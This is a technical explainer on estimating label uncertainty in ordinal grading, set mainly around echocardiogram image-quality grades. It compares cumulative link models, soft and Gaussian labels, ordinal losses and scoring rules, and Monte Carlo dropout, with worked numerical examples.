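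One alternative is to count everything above 0.75 as Excellent and everything below 0.25 as Poor. The areas then sum to 1 without renormalization. For f = 0.95 and g = 0.2, this raises the probability of Excellent from 0.74 to 0.84.

### Fixed boundaries and learned thresholds

Statisticians have long used open-ended outer classes in cumulative link models, which *Median bias reduction in cumulative link models* (2020) traces to work by McCullagh in 1980. In these models an ordinal label is a coarse reading of a hidden continuous variable. Thresholds θ₁, θ₂ and so on divide the hidden scale into classes, and

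P(class k or lower) = F(θₖ − f(x))

where F is the CDF of the noise. Gaussian noise gives the probit version. Logistic noise gives the proportional odds model, in which a change in f multiplies the odds of being at or below a class by the same factor at every threshold. If f rises by 0.69, for instance, the odds of "Poor", of "Fair or lower" and of "Good or lower" all halve.

McCullagh's f(x) was a weighted sum of a few measurements. Vargas, Gutiérrez and Hervás-Martínez (2019), in *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification*, replaced it with a convolutional network that ends in a single neuron. The network learns the thresholds along with its other parameters. Each threshold is the previous one plus a squared number, which keeps them in order. *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) adds an exponential instead, which is always positive, so two thresholds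 can never coincide. *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction in tabletop RPG game* (2026) uses a similar model to predict the levels of game monsters and trains the score and thresholds together on the likelihood.

Vargas and colleagues also tried the complementary log-log, an asymmetric curve that suits data whose cumulative probability rises slowly at first and then sharply near 1. A single Gaussian or Laplace curve cannot fit this pattern. But their loss rewarded closeness to the labelled grade rather than accurate probabilities, so the outputs need checking before they are used as label distributions.

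In all three models the noise has the same width for every input, so the class probabilities depend only on f. Two recordings in the middle of the Fair band therefore get the same probabilities, even if graders disagree more about one than the other. CDF-Prob can give them different probabilities by varying g. With f = 0.375, a g of 0.05 gives Fair a probability of 0.99, while a g of 0.2 gives 0.24 for Poor, 0.48 for Fair, 0.24 for Good and 0.03 for Excellent.

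Statistical versions with a variable spread already existed. Christensen, in *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal*, calls them scale effects and credits McCullagh among others with the idea. The probability of class k or lower becomes

P(class k or lower) = Φ((θₖ − f(x)) ÷ g(x))

Apart from its closed ends, Gaussian CDF-Prob is this model with fixed thresholds and with a neural network supplying f and g.

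Fixed thresholds give g a unit. Christensen shows that the grades cannot determine the mean and standard deviation of the hidden variable if the thresholds are also unknown. For example, thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 with f = 0.6 and g = 0.1 produce the same probabilities as thresholds of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 with f = 6 and g = 1. A model with learned thresholds can still estimate that one recording has twice the spread of another, but "a spread of 0.1" has no meaning until someone fixes the scale. The percentage boundaries in Liao and colleagues' data fix it, so 0.1 means ten percentage points of image quality. If the cardiologist's actual boundaries were elsewhere, for example at 30% instead of 25%, f and g would shift to compensate for part of the error.

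With four grades, learning the three thresholds adds only one free quantity, the ratio of the two inner bands' widths, if f and g can adjust to offset any shift or stretch of the scale. Spacing the thresholds equally fixes this ratio at 1. With ten grades there would be seven such quantities, and a wrong assumption about the spacing could do more harm.

The spacing between learned thresholds also need not reflect clinical distance. Of Vargas and colleagues' training images for diabetic eye disease, 25,810 show no disease, 2,443 show mild disease, 5,292 moderate, 873 severe and 708 proliferative, the most advanced stage. A logistic model that ignored the images and matched only these frequencies would have thresholds at about 1.02, 1.41, 3.05 and 3.88. The moderate band would be four times as wide as the mild one because moderate disease is more common. A network that uses the images can correct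 this, but its thresholds still depend on the data and on how well it separates the classes.

*Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025) analyzes such models under the assumption that the earlier layers can produce any features in the last hidden layer for any training example. With fixed thresholds and very weak regularization, the examples of each class collapse to a single hidden value. For an inner class, this value settles midway between the class's two thresholds, where a symmetric curve of fixed width gives the class the largest area.

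For the ultrasound grades, the result would place every training recording labelled Fair at 0.375 and every one labelled Good at 0.625. Two nearly identical recordings with different grades would then both look undisputed. The analysis does not include a predicted spread, but if the network were flexible enough to separate the two recordings, training would not keep g large either. CDF-Prob's estimate of disagreement therefore depends on the network being unable to separate similar recordings, even though the loss has a finite minimum.

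### Related uncertainty layers in echocardiography

Several of the same researchers applied the idea of label uncertainty to other heart measurements. *Dual-View Joint Estimation of Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction with Uncertainty Modelling* (Behnami, Liao and colleagues, 2019) estimates the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Cardiologists trace the ventricle in images from different views or judge the fraction by eye. With both methods, results vary between observers and when the same observer repeats the measurement.

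Behnami and colleagues trained a network on 1,751 pairs of video loops, each pair showing two views of the heart. The network estimates the results of both methods together, without tracing the ventricle. Its uncertainty layer handles both numerical labels and classes by predicting a mean and a spread. These define a curve that gives a density for a number and an area for a class. On 430 test patients, the network's average error was 4.5 percentage points, but an accurate mean doesn't show that the predicted spread matches the variation among cardiologists.

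*Deep Video Networks for Automatic Assessment of Aortic Stenosis in Echocardiography* (Ginsberg, Tal and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for assessing the severity of aortic stenosis, in which calcium stiffens the valve between the heart and the main artery so that it opens less. According to *ProtoASNet* (Vaseli, Gu and colleagues, 2023), this system uses ordinal regression and estimates the aleatoric uncertainty that comes from uncertain training labels.

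Vaseli and colleagues took a different approach to the same task. Their network compares a video with learned examples, or prototypes, of each severity class and with a separate set of prototypes for ambiguous videos. Similarity to the second set determines α, a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the uncertainty. During training, the network can use α to borrow part of the correct answer at a price. If p is its probability for the labelled class, the loss is

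loss = −ln[(1 − α) p + α] − 0.3 ln(1 − α)

Borrowing lowers the loss only if p is below 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.77. For a video evenly split between two classes, the best α is 0.54, which reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.49. This holds whether the two classes are adjacent or at opposite ends of the scale, because the loss contains only the probability of the labelled class. Unlike g, α is unrelated to the distances between grades.

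In their tests, α identified the network's mistakes better than the entropy of its class probabilities did. The new system was slightly more accurate than Ginsberg and colleagues' when combining all the videos from an examination (80.0% against 78.3%) and slightly less accurate on single videos. The severity labels came from Doppler measurements of blood flow, and the dataset included only examinations in which those measurements agreed. This excluded many cases with doubtful labels, so α probably reflects poor views of the valve more than inconsistency among graders.

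## Training on whole label distributions, and how the loss shapes them

CDF-Prob derives all four class probabilities from two numbers, so it can only predict distributions that one of its curves can produce. An ordinary classifier doesn't have this restriction, because its softmax layer can turn four raw scores, one per grade, into any positive probabilities that sum to 1. Liao and colleagues trained such a network for comparison, with the same feature layers as CDF-Prob. This network doesn't output f or g, so a user has to read the spread from the class probabilities. The meaning of those probabilities depends on the labels and the loss used in training.

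### Soft labels from repeated gradings

If the cardiologist graded a recording Fair once and Good once, an ordinary label would have to leave out one of the grades. A soft label is a training target that spreads probability over several classes, here 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If q is the soft label and p the prediction, the cross-entropy is

cross-entropy = −Σ q ln p

Many papers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

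KL divergence = Σ q ln(q ÷ p) = cross-entropy − entropy of q

The entropy of q depends only on the label, so the network cannot change it. Cross-entropy and KL divergence therefore differ by a constant and train the network in the same way, as Liao and colleagues point out. For the earlier prediction of 0.05, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.10, the KL divergence is 0.857 − 0.693 = 0.164. The two losses are no longer equivalent if p and q are swapped in the KL formula. The reversed divergence would be infinite here, because a softmax gives Poor a small positive probability and the soft label gives it zero.

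Because of the constant, the lowest possible cross-entropy is zero for a recording with two equal grades and 0.693 for one with two different grades. The two grades differed for 47.4% of the 5,151 recordings that the cardiologist regraded, so even a perfect fit to these soft labels would have an average cross-entropy of 0.33.

A soft label made from two gradings is still coarse. If the cardiologist would grade a recording Fair 90% of the time and Good 10% of the time, two independent gradings agree 82% of the time, and the soft label is an even split the other 18%. No single soft label can equal the true distribution, although their average does, so the network still has to learn the proportions from many similar recordings. If it memorizes its labels instead, it will at least predict an even split for recordings whose two grades differ, where a network trained on single grades would become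 almost certain.

### Averaging two grades or drawing one

A network can also train on one of the two grades, drawn at random at each step. For a softmax with cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to a class's score is that class's predicted probability minus its label value. Training raises a score when the slope is negative and lowers it when the slope is positive. The table gives the slopes for the recording above.

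| Grade | Prediction | Slope, averaged label | Slope, Fair drawn | Slope, Good drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fair | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.55 | 0.45 |
| Good | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Excellent | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last two columns average to the slopes for the averaged label, so both methods push the network in the same direction in the long run. But each draw moves the slopes for Fair and Good 0.5 away from their averages, which adds a variance of 0.25. Even when the prediction is exactly right, at 0.5 for each grade, a drawn label produces slopes of plus and minus 0.5, so the scores keep moving back and forth unless the learning rate falls or each step averages over many recordings. With 100 disputed recordings in a batch, the typical deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

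Liao and colleagues use a case with two equally likely classes to explain why training on randomly drawn labels still moves the network towards equal probabilities. If the network gives one class a probability of 0.8, drawing that class pushes the probability up with a slope of 1.25, while drawing the other pushes it down with a slope of 5. They expected random draws to explore more and averaging over the labels to be more stable. Averaging gave higher accuracy for most of their networks, but not for the free-form classifier.

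With cross-entropy, averaging two labels gives the same loss as averaging the losses for each label. This is not true of the Gaussian density loss in PDF-Prob. Averaging the losses for Fair and Good gives a best spread of 0.125, but averaging their midpoints first gives a single label of 0.5 with no scatter, so the best spread is zero.

### Bell curves placed around a single label

Label distribution learning trains a network to match a whole distribution for each input. *D3O* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces its use in estimating people's ages from photographs. Most datasets have only one label per image, so designers often build the distribution by centring a Gaussian curve on that label. For a face labelled 30, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of two years gives a probability of about 0.20 to age 30, 0.18 each to 29 and 31, and 0.12 each to 28 and 32. *Deep Neural Networks with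 Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (Dvora, Haba and Singer, 2026) describes similar labels based on beta, Poisson, binomial and exponential formulas.

The designer chose the two years, so the network's predicted spread is partly the designer's assumption. If the curve is symmetric and far from the ends of the scale, then

variance of the best prediction = variance of the original labels + variance of the designer's curve

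If a group of similar faces all have the label 30, the best prediction is the designer's curve, with a standard deviation of 2. If the labels scatter with a standard deviation of 3, the best prediction has a variance of 9 + 4 = 13, or a standard deviation of about 3.6. A user who knows the width of the curve can subtract its variance from the predicted variance to estimate the real scatter.

Without this correction, the predicted spread can be misleading. Doubling the width of the curve doubles the spread for every undisputed face, although the labels disagree no more than before. A network that has memorized its training labels also returns a spread of two years for each of those faces, which looks more reasonable than zero but contains no information about graders. Methods that learn the width from the data are an exception. Dvora and colleagues mention a network for grading disease that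 predicts the width of an asymmetric Gaussian for each image.

### Breast density in 100 classes

A study of mammograms shows that a free-form network can learn a fine-grained spread from single labels, without a hand-made curve. In *Model uncertainty estimates for deep learning mammographic density prediction*, Squires, Kuling and colleagues (2024) used 151,806 images to predict the percentage of dense breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer that experts can estimate by eye. Two readers from a pool of 19 had marked each image's density on a ten-centimetre line. The researchers averaged the two scores and assigned the result to one of 100 classes. Each label put all its probability on one class, so the network could learn a spread only from differences between the labels of similar images.

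The network gave a probability to each of the 100 classes. Squires and colleagues used the mean of this distribution as the predicted density and its standard deviation as the uncertainty. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 8.38 percentage points, compared with 8.42 for an ordinary regression network, a difference well within the margin of error. Predicting a full distribution therefore did not reduce accuracy, even though cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes and penalises probability placed one class away from the label as much as probability placed 50 classes away. With about 100,000 training images, the network could probably learn which classes were neighbours from the labels of similar images.

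To test the uncertainty estimates, Squires and colleagues sorted 25,158 new images into six groups by predicted standard deviation. In the groups with higher standard deviations, predictions differed more from the labels on average, and predictions for separate views of the same woman's breasts differed more from each other. These results support using the standard deviations to rank images by uncertainty, but they do not show that the standard deviations are the right size.

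Squires and colleagues call the result "model uncertainty". In the terms used here it is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, because it comes from a single label distribution predicted by one network. It also describes the scatter of averaged scores. If two readers' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of their average is only 7.1. Averaging also removes the readers' disagreement from the labels, since scores of 20 and 40 produce the same label as two scores of 30. Soft labels made from both scores would have kept that disagreement.

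According to the paper's abstract, uncertainty was higher where pairs of readers differed more. The evidence is that both quantities vary similarly across the range of densities; the paper does not compare them image by image. Squires and colleagues acknowledge that part of this pattern may be automatic. On a scale from 1 to 100, a distribution with a mean of 5 can have a standard deviation of at most 19.5, while one with a mean of 50 can reach 49.5. The spread of predictions near the ends of the scale is therefore limited, however much the readers differ.

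### Graders split between the extremes

Suppose half the graders call a recording Poor and the other half call it Excellent. A free-form network can predict probabilities of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5 for the four grades, with a loss of 0.69. With a single Gaussian, the best CDF-Prob can do is a very wide curve centred on 0.5, which gives each grade a probability of about 0.25 and has a loss of about 1.4. It would make the same prediction if the graders chose all four grades equally often, so a user could not tell the two cases apart.

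Open-ended outer classes, as in cumulative link models, partly avoid the problem. A Gaussian with f = 0.5 and g = 1 then gives 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40, because most of the curve lies below 0.25 or above 0.75. But a single Gaussian still cannot split the probability between Poor and Good and leave out Fair. A mixture of curves can represent both patterns.

Training a model on single-peaked labels restricts it less than forcing its outputs to be single-peaked. Suppose each grade is replaced with a soft label whose probability falls by a factor of 2.7 with each step away from the grade. Poor becomes 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and Excellent becomes the reverse. If half the labels are Poor and half are Excellent, the best prediction from a model with unconstrained outputs is their average, 0.34, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.34. The soft labels move some probability to the middle grades, but the prediction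 still has peaks at Poor and Excellent.

How often such splits occur depends on where the labels come from. Haas and Hüllermeier use a distinction that the statistician J. A. Anderson made in 1984 between grouped continuous and assessed ordinal labels. Grouped continuous labels, such as age bands, divide a measurable quantity into intervals. Someone unsure of a person's age will usually hesitate between neighbouring bands, so a single peak is plausible. Assessed labels come from a person's judgement, and two assessors may weigh features differently and reach distant grades. Haas and Hüllermeier consider the single-peak assumption rather arbitrary for assessed labels, and Anderson expected larger errors in them.

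The ultrasound grades combine both types. They refer to a percentage scale, but the cardiologist assigned them by eye. The scoring chart behind the scale gives points for visible heart structures, centring, depth and gain (the brightness setting), so a sharp but badly centred image could receive different grades depending on how an assessor weighs these. But only 1.5% of the recordings received two grades more than one step apart, so the single peak probably does little harm to CDF-Prob on this dataset. However, the repeated grades came from one person, and a group of cardiologists might split more widely.

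Going by the same figure, so few recordings were graded Poor once and Good once that they are unlikely to have had much effect on the free-form classifier. Liao and colleagues suggested that these recordings might explain its lower accuracy with averaged grades, by leading it to treat the two grades as close together.

### Losses that favour certainty

The loss can also train a network to predict a distribution without spread, even when its output could represent that spread. Haas and Hüllermeier consider three ordered classes that are equally likely for a given input. Under cross-entropy, the uniform prediction has the lowest possible expected loss, 1.10, while putting all the probability on the middle class gives an infinite expected loss.

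An absolute-distance loss gives the opposite ranking. It multiplies each class's predicted probability by that class's distance from the label and adds up the results:

loss = Σ p(k) × |k − label|

The expected distance from the label is 1 for each outer class and 0.67 for the middle one. A uniform prediction has an expected loss of 0.89, while putting all the probability on the middle class gives 0.67. Moving probability to the class with the smallest expected distance always lowers this loss, so a network trained on it learns to be certain even when the labels are random. If the labels are evenly split between Poor and Excellent, all four grades have the same expected distance, 1.5, and every prediction has the same loss.

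Haas and Hüllermeier also include the squared earth mover's distance among the losses that give the wrong incentive. In its usual form for ordered classes, this loss adds up the squared differences between predicted and observed cumulative probabilities:

loss = Σ [P(class k or lower) − (1 if the label is k or lower, otherwise 0)]²

Their objection does not apply to this version, which does not favour false certainty. In the example with three classes, the expected loss is 0.44 for the uniform prediction and 0.67 for certainty in the middle class. The loss, known as the ranked probability score, accounts for the distance between classes. It is a proper scoring rule because each term of the expected loss is lowest when the predicted cumulative probability equals the true one.

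Squires and colleagues in effect used this loss for a second network. Each of its 100 outputs estimated the probability that the density was in or above a given class, and training minimized the squared error of these estimates. Its typical error was also 8.38 points. They measured uncertainty as the distance between the classes where the outputs fell below 0.68 and 0.32. They describe this as a 68% interval, but only 36% of the probability lies between those points. A central 68% interval would run from 0.84 to 0.16.

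Two proper scoring rules can still perform differently on limited data. Haas and Hüllermeier therefore also compared cross-entropy with ordinal losses, measuring accuracy and how well the uncertainty identified errors. The ordinal losses did well on measures that give partial credit for near misses, but their uncertainty was less useful. They tended to compress the predicted distributions into narrow single peaks, which removed variance that would have helped identify unreliable predictions. Haas and Hüllermeier conclude that such peaks can help predict labels made by grouping continuous values, but they recommend cross-entropy when reliable uncertainty is important. Their main benchmarks used tabular data, so the result may not hold for images.

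### Newer losses and learned soft labels

Dvora and colleagues propose an ordinal cross-entropy that makes some mistakes more costly than others. If m is the labelled class, the loss for one image is

loss = −c(m, m) ln p(m) − Σ c(m, i) ln(1 − p(i)), summed over the other classes i

The weights c come from a table of costs, which can penalize underestimating a disease more than overestimating it. Unequal weights also shift the predicted probabilities. In one such table, c is 1 for the correct class, 0.2 for a grade one step too high and 0.4 for a grade one step too low. If the labels for similar images are evenly split between two neighbouring grades, the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts 46% for the milder grade and 54% for the more severe one. This shift may be a sensible precaution when choosing a treatment, but the prediction no longer estimates how graders would vote. A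 hospital could instead train with a proper scoring rule and apply the costs afterwards, when it chooses a grade.

The experiments, on 3,662 photographs of the retina, measured accuracy, the average penalty for errors and three other aspects of performance. They did not measure calibration, although the abstract reports better calibration than existing ordinal methods. When errors in both directions carried equal penalties, the new loss gave a lower average penalty than ordinary cross-entropy on two of three network designs, and the differences were small (1.081 against 1.098 on one of them). With unequal penalties, it did better on all three.

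The same experiments give some indirect evidence about hand-made soft labels. Dvora and colleagues tested four formulas and also reported the AUC, which measures how well the predicted probability of a class ranks its members above other images. All four formulas lowered the AUC on two of the three networks, while two of the formulas raised it on the third. On one of the two networks where every formula lowered the AUC, binomial labels reduced it from 0.878 to 0.694, while accuracy fell only from 77.4% to 73.9%. A soft label can therefore leave most predicted grades correct and still make the probabilities much less informative.

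D3O, the method of Dong and colleagues, replaces the fixed curve with a soft label that changes during training. It uses distillation, in which one network (the student) learns from the predicted probabilities of another (the teacher). The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. It compares the image with text descriptions of the grades and outputs a distribution over the grades. The student learns to match this distribution through the KL divergence, while ordinary cross-entropy keeps its predictions close to the original label. A further penalty applies when the teacher scores another grade above the labelled one, and it grows with the distance between the two grades.

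The teacher's distribution adds no human gradings, so its spread may come from gaps in what the network has learned as well as from disagreement among graders. Dong and colleagues' plots show that the distribution covers many classes early in training and later becomes more concentrated. The spread for the same image therefore depends partly on how long the network has trained.

D3O raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.7% on a set of faces sorted into age groups, and from 76.5% to 77.5% on photographs rated for beauty. It also performed better than two other methods when the researchers moved 10% to 50% of the training labels to a neighbouring class. But they evaluated the predictions by accuracy and mean absolute error, without testing calibration or comparing the distributions with those of human graders. At least five people rated each photograph in the beauty dataset, but the evaluation used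 only the median of their ratings. If five people give ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the median is 3, so a network that confidently predicts 3 counts as correct although four of the five raters chose an extreme.

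## Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles: uncertainty from repeated passes

The networks described so far each use one set of weights to predict one label distribution per recording. A second training run could produce different weights that fit the training grades equally well but give a different distribution for the same recording. A single network's output does not show how much the two distributions would differ. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) is meant to estimate this from one trained network by repeating the prediction with randomly chosen units switched off each time.

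### Random masks and distributions over weights

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step it sets a random share of the units to zero, so the network cannot rely on any particular one. Normally all the units are active again once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on:

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
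2. For a new input, draw a random mask that switches off, say, 20% of the units, and run one forward pass.
3. Repeat with a new mask each time until there are T outputs.
4. Use the average of the outputs as the prediction and their variance as the model uncertainty.

Training does not change, so the method also works on existing networks that already used dropout.

The justification comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian neural network starts with a probability distribution over its weights, and the training data narrow it to a posterior distribution, which favours weights that fit the data. The network then makes a prediction by averaging over all possible sets of weights in proportion to their posterior probability. With millions of weights nobody can calculate this average exactly, so Gal and Ghahramani replaced the posterior with a distribution that is easy to sample. Switching off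 a unit is equivalent to setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each random mask gives one random set of weights. *MOrdReD* (Pérez Orozco, Abbati and Roberts, 2018) describes a network with n units under dropout as a collection of 2ⁿ thinned networks that share most of their weights.

Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, approximately minimizes the KL divergence between the distribution over weights that dropout creates and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. A deep Gaussian process is a model that places probabilities directly on functions. The result requires dropout before every layer of weights, but many image networks use it only near the output.

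### The constant noise term in plain regression

Suppose the network predicts only a quality score and trains with squared error. Gal and Ghahramani's formula for its total uncertainty is

predictive variance = variance of the T outputs + 1 ÷ τ

The second term stands for noise in the labels. The constant τ depends on the dropout rate, the size of the training set, the weight penalty and an assumption about how smooth the function is. None of these varies with the input, so the label-noise term is the same for every recording.

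Every cardiologist might grade one recording Good, while half grade another Fair and half grade it Excellent. Both recordings have a mean of 0.625 on the midpoint scale. If the network has been trained on enough recordings of both kinds, every pass returns about 0.625 for each, so the estimated uncertainty is equally small. More passes would not reveal the cardiologists' disagreement about the second recording, because each pass estimates only the mean.

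A constant noise term can still be good enough on average. On all ten standard regression datasets tested, Gal and Ghahramani's method gave new data a higher likelihood than two earlier Bayesian methods did. But they chose τ to maximize the likelihood on held-out data, so the test measures total uncertainty and does not show whether the variation between passes is the right size.

### A predicted distribution inside each pass

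Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, combined dropout with a predicted spread. Their network has two outputs, like PDF-Prob, and each pass t returns a mean fₜ and a standard deviation gₜ. Under pass t, the expected square of a label is fₜ² + gₜ². Averaging this over the passes and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the total variance:

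total variance = average of (f² + g²) − (average of f)²

Regrouping the terms separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

total variance = average of g² + [average of f² − (average of f)²]

The average of g² is the data variance, the noise that the passes predict. The expression in brackets is the model variance, the scatter of the predicted means. The formula for a CDF-Prob mixture has the same form, but one set of weights produces all ten of its curves, so the scatter of their means describes disagreement among graders rather than the differences among versions of the network that dropout captures.

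Suppose three passes predict means of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The data variance is 0.1² = 0.010. The means lie 0.2, 0 and 0.2 from their average, so the model variance is 0.08 ÷ 3 = 0.027, and the total variance is 0.037. If all three passes instead predict a mean of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.19, the total variance is almost the same, but all of it is data variance. A single pass in the first case would give a standard deviation of only 0.1, about half the total of 0.19, and its mean might be 0.4 or 0.8.

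Label distributions can also be split by entropy. Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, developed such splits for Bayesian networks, and Haas and Hüllermeier write them out for ordered classes:

entropy of the average distribution = average entropy of the passes + mutual information

The average entropy is the data part of the uncertainty, and the mutual information is the model part. The mutual information measures how much one would learn about the label by finding out which weights are right. It equals the average KL divergence of each pass from the average distribution, so it is zero only if all the passes give the same probabilities. The table applies both splits to the example, using CDF-Prob's class boundaries.

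| | Passes disagree | Passes agree |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Spread in each pass | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Data variance | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| Model variance | 0.027 | 0 |
| Average probability of Poor, Fair, Good, Excellent | 0.02, 0.31, 0.42, 0.25 | 0.03, 0.27, 0.49, 0.20 |
| Entropy of the average | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Average entropy | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| Mutual information | 0.50 | 0 |

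The average probabilities are similar, so only the split tells the two cases apart.

The variance and entropy splits do not always agree. If two passes both predict a mean of 0.625 but one has a spread of 0.05 and the other 0.25, the model variance is zero, although one pass predicts near-unanimity and the other wide disagreement. The mutual information is 0.24, because it compares whole distributions. But entropy ignores the order of the grades, so the mutual information is 0.69 whether the passes are split evenly between certainty of Fair and certainty of Good, or between certainty of Poor and certainty of Excellent. With the grades numbered 1 to 4, the model variance is 0.25 in the first case and 2.25 in the second, but this numbering assumes equal steps between grades.

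### Two designs that combine the parts

A classifier needs no extra output for data noise, because the class probabilities in each pass already express it. In MOrdReD, Pérez Orozco and colleagues divided the values of a time series into up to 300 ordered bins, which serve as the classes, and trained a recurrent network to predict a probability for each bin. To make a forecast, they averaged the probabilities from 100 dropout passes. The average can have several peaks, for example when the series may either rise or fall.

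Within one pass, they kept the same mask for every step of the series. Otherwise, different thinned networks would process different steps, and the pass would no longer represent one set of weights. The same precaution would apply to the ultrasound network, whose recurrent layer combines ten frames.

MOrdReD was compared with four competitors on 45 time series, each forecast 1,000 steps ahead. On every measure, it ranked first on more series than any competitor did. The weakest competitor was the same kind of network, trained with squared error to predict a single number. This comparison supports predicting a distribution over bins, but it does not isolate the effect of dropout. Pérez Orozco and colleagues reported only the combined distribution, without separating data noise from model uncertainty.

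Luo and colleagues estimate model uncertainty and data noise in separate output branches of their network for infants' movements. One branch uses dropout, and the variance of its predicted probability over repeated passes gives the model uncertainty. The other predicts the data noise without dropout, so it has no random masks to disturb the estimate. The disadvantage is that this second branch gives no sign of how reliable its estimate is. Kendall and Gal's design at least shows how much the predicted spread varies from pass to pass.

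### Clear and ambiguous, familiar and unfamiliar

The table shows what each method should return for four ultrasound recordings. "Familiar" means the training set contains many similar recordings from the same type of machine.

| Recording | Grades from many cardiologists | Predicted spread from one pass | Variation between passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, familiar | Nearly unanimous | Small | Small |
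| Ambiguous, familiar | Divided | Large | Small |
| Clear, unfamiliar | Nearly unanimous | Not constrained by the data | Should be large |
| Ambiguous, unfamiliar | Divided | Not constrained by the data | Should be large |

Training fits the predicted spread to the errors on familiar recordings, so the spread for an unfamiliar type is an extrapolation. It will probably be large if the new machine's images resemble noisy images from the old machines, and small if they resemble clean ones. The user can't tell from either value how much cardiologists would disagree.

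Large variation between passes would warn the user about both unfamiliar recordings, but it could not show which of them is ambiguous.

Kendall and Gal tested this pattern with networks that estimate the distance to each point in a photograph. They trained the networks on a quarter, a half and all of one dataset, then tested them on new images from the same dataset and on indoor scenes from another.

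| Training data | Test images | Data variance | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Same dataset | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| One half | Same dataset | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All | Same dataset | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| One quarter | Other dataset | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All | Other dataset | 0.461 | 4.87 |

As the amount of training data increased, the data variance hardly changed, while the model variance fell by almost two thirds. On the other dataset, the model variance rose and the data variance fell slightly. Kendall and Gal concluded that data variance does not increase for unfamiliar inputs.

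Their experiment with labelled street scenes fits that conclusion less well. When a network trained on all the street scenes received indoor images, its measure of model uncertainty rose almost ninefold, but the entropy they used to measure data noise also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Such a change is expected of an extrapolated quantity, which can go up or down.

They also found that a network with only a predicted spread and a network with only dropout ranked their errors about equally well. They suggested that each kind of uncertainty partly compensates when the network cannot express the other. A predicted spread can therefore help find mistakes even when some come from ignorance. Testing how well the two kinds separate in practice requires comparison with real graders.

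### When all the passes extrapolate alike

Variation between passes does not always grow with distance from the training data. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air and used them to extrapolate the series. With ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, the variation grew with distance from the data. With tanh units, whose output levels off, the variation stayed bounded and was so small that Gal and Ghahramani magnified it eightfold to show it on a graph.

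In another test they rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps and ran each version 100 times, with dropout on, through a network trained on upright digits. In the middle of the rotation the network classified the image as a 5, but the probability of that class varied between passes over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, an uncertainty that a single pass could have hidden.

In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) found that MC dropout with ReLU units was fairly well calibrated near the centre of the training data. Far from the data, it gave probabilities close to 1 with almost no variation between passes. They created two overlapping classes of points on a plane, so they knew the true class probabilities everywhere. Most training points lay within about 30 units of the centre, and the distant test points lay 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units from it.

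The output layer helps explain the difference from the carbon dioxide test. Far from the data, a ReLU network's raw scores change roughly in proportion to distance. If three passes return raw scores of 10, 15 and 20 in favour of the same class, a logistic function turns all three into probabilities above 0.9999. PDF-Prob and CDF-Prob also send the mean through a logistic function, so their passes could agree on one end of the quality scale even when their raw outputs differ.

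Grefsrud and colleagues tried many other settings, but those that gave less extreme predictions far from the training data usually produced networks that had learned the task poorly. Ensembles of separately trained networks with ReLU units had the same problem, and switching to tanh units helped only sometimes. The result shows that repeated passes don't always detect unfamiliar inputs, but because the data were deliberately simple, it can't be used to estimate how often they fail on medical images.

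### Dependence on the dropout rate

The user chooses the dropout rate, which affects how much the passes vary. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) describes the two extremes, where all the passes are identical if every unit stays on and all the weights are zero if every unit is off. Between these extremes, the user can increase or decrease the variation without any change in the evidence.

In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, Keerthana and Hussain (2026) measured the effect on a network that assigns patient records to five unordered disease groups. They trained it with several dropout rates and ran 100 passes for each of 150 test records.

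| Dropout rate | Accuracy | Mutual information | Average entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.3% | 0.066 | 0.292 | 0.022 |
| 0.2 | 93.3% | 0.136 | 0.368 | 0.067 |
| 0.3 | 93.3% | 0.158 | 0.367 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.138 |

Model uncertainty more than tripled between the lowest and highest dropout rates, although accuracy did not change. The uncertainty attributed to data noise also rose by half. The dataset has only 1,000 records, which may be synthetic, but the pattern agrees with *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023). That tutorial reports that MC dropout was also sensitive to training length and the number of weights.

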